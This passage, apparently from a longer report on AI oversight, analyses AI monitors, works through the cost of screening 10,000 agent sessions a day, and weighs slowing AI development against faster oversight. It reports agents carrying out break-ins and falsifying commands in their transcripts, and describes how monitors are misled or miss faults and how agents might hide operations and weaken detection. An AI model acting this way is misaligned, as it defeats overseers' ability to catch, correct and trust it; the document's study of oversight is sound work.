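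A monitor may do better if it doesn't read the agent's justifications. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the malicious software incident, without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than the copy that had carried out the attack. But AISI's sandbox test shows that monitors limited to actions miss things too. A company would do better to run one monitor on actions and another on reasoning, since an argument that misleads the reasoning monitor may never reach the one that checks actions.

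Companies can also have people attack the monitors. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

### Screening 10,000 sessions a day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and has people read a random 1% of them. It is considering whether to have an AI monitor screen every session and give people only the ones it flags. Assume that:

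- one session in 100,000 contains a harmful action, or one every ten days on average, and these sessions occur independently
- a person takes 15 minutes to check a session and can do this for six hours a day
- people reading a random sample recognize 60% of the harmful sessions in it
- the monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones
- people check every flag the same day and recognize 75% of the harmful sessions among them.

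The monitor and the people behind it together catch 80% × 75%, or 60%, of all harmful sessions. Using the earlier sampling formula, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | People read a random 1% | Monitor screens everything |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions people check each day | 100 | About 100, nearly all false alarms |
| Staff time each day | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Share of harmful sessions caught | 0.6% | 60% |
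| Average wait for the first catch | 4.6 years | 17 days |
| Harmful sessions by then, on average | 167 | 1.7 |

Either arrangement needs slightly more than four people on duty every day. Screening adds the cost of running the monitor, but it makes the wait a hundred times shorter because the same people review sessions that look more suspicious.

Reviewers may recognize less than the assumed 75% of the harmful sessions flagged to them. They would see about 1,250 false alarms for each correct one, so each reviewer would see a harmful session about once in seven weeks. If boredom reduced the share they recognize to 10%, the average wait to catch one would rise to 125 days. Testing them with planted cases would show whether this was happening. A monitor that flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions would cut false alarms to ten a day and checking time to two and a half hours, provided it still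 caught as many harmful sessions.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. If the monitor has a 20% chance of missing each harmful session, it will probably catch the next one. But if it cannot detect one type of fault in five, it will never flag that type, however often it occurs. Random human review might eventually find it, but that would take 4.6 years on average and require another 25 hours of work a day. A second monitor of a different design would be faster, but if it had the same false-alarm rate, people would have to clear up to 200 false alarms a day.

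The example also assumes complete screening, which even Anthropic had not achieved by August 2026. Its monitors covered all of the written reasoning from common types of internal agent, but as little as 0.02% of some other traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would miss, on average, 499 out of 500 harmful sessions.

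### Slow the models or speed up oversight?

Companies keep training new models while they work on these problems. By the time Anthropic discovered the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, three other Claude models had also carried out break-ins. If a company takes six months to find and understand a fault and releases a model every two months, it releases about three models before it can apply what it has learned. It could halve that number by finding and understanding faults twice as fast or by releasing models half as often.

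In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. The statement had 1,134 signatories by July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

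Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's second essay, which proposed principles for legislation, including audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

More time helps only if organizations use it well. Robodebt's officials had years and spent much of that time defending the scheme. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features, but it still overlooked outside evaluations.

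UK AISI is working to speed up oversight. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it acknowledges that AI has outpaced several oversight practices and offers to develop better ones with companies, but does not seek to make them mandatory. Faster oversight reduces both the harm from each fault and the number of models released in the meantime, whereas slower releases alone would not reduce both. But nobody knows how quickly monitoring can improve while models are becoming harder to monitor.

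The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defense. Robodebt and AXA Rosenberg support this emphasis, since much of the delay in both cases came after people knew about the fault.

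Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, doubts that there will always be time to recover. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants common rules, enforced uniformly. In August 2026 she also predicted that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models. Cotra is unsure that another warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack would come first.

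### Can the harm still be undone?

These views differ most on whether an organization that discovers a fault late can still repair the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. For the kinds of misalignment it already knows about, the company considers catastrophic harm from either type of threat likely to be mitigated when its own staff use the models.

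If an undetected fault has a 0.1% chance each day of causing irreversible harm, the cumulative risk is 0.9% after nine days, the time OpenAI took to connect its agents to the attack, and 9.5% after 100 days. Shortening the lag therefore reduces the risk of permanent harm. But if a single action can cause that harm, only a check before the action can prevent it.

The calculation treats the daily risk and the lag as independent. In Cotra's scenario they are linked, because agents that interfere with monitoring lengthen the lag as they become more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on institutions would favor organizations adopting AI slowly and keeping the ability to override it. Agents would then have fewer chances to do permanent damage before someone notices.

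The 2026 incidents offer some support to both sides. The companies could revoke stolen credentials and rebuild systems, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. But nobody can take back copied data, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified commands in their transcripts. Cotra acknowledges that those agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. These cases can't settle whether later agents will be able to hide, or will want to.

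Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well people oversee agents' actions, how much AI research AI performs, and how companies divide their computing power. If companies also regularly published how long each new model's unauthorized actions went unnoticed, in staged tests and in real use, outsiders could see whether oversight was catching up. They would have to interpret any improvement carefully, because a model that had become better at hiding such actions would also leave fewer incidents to count.
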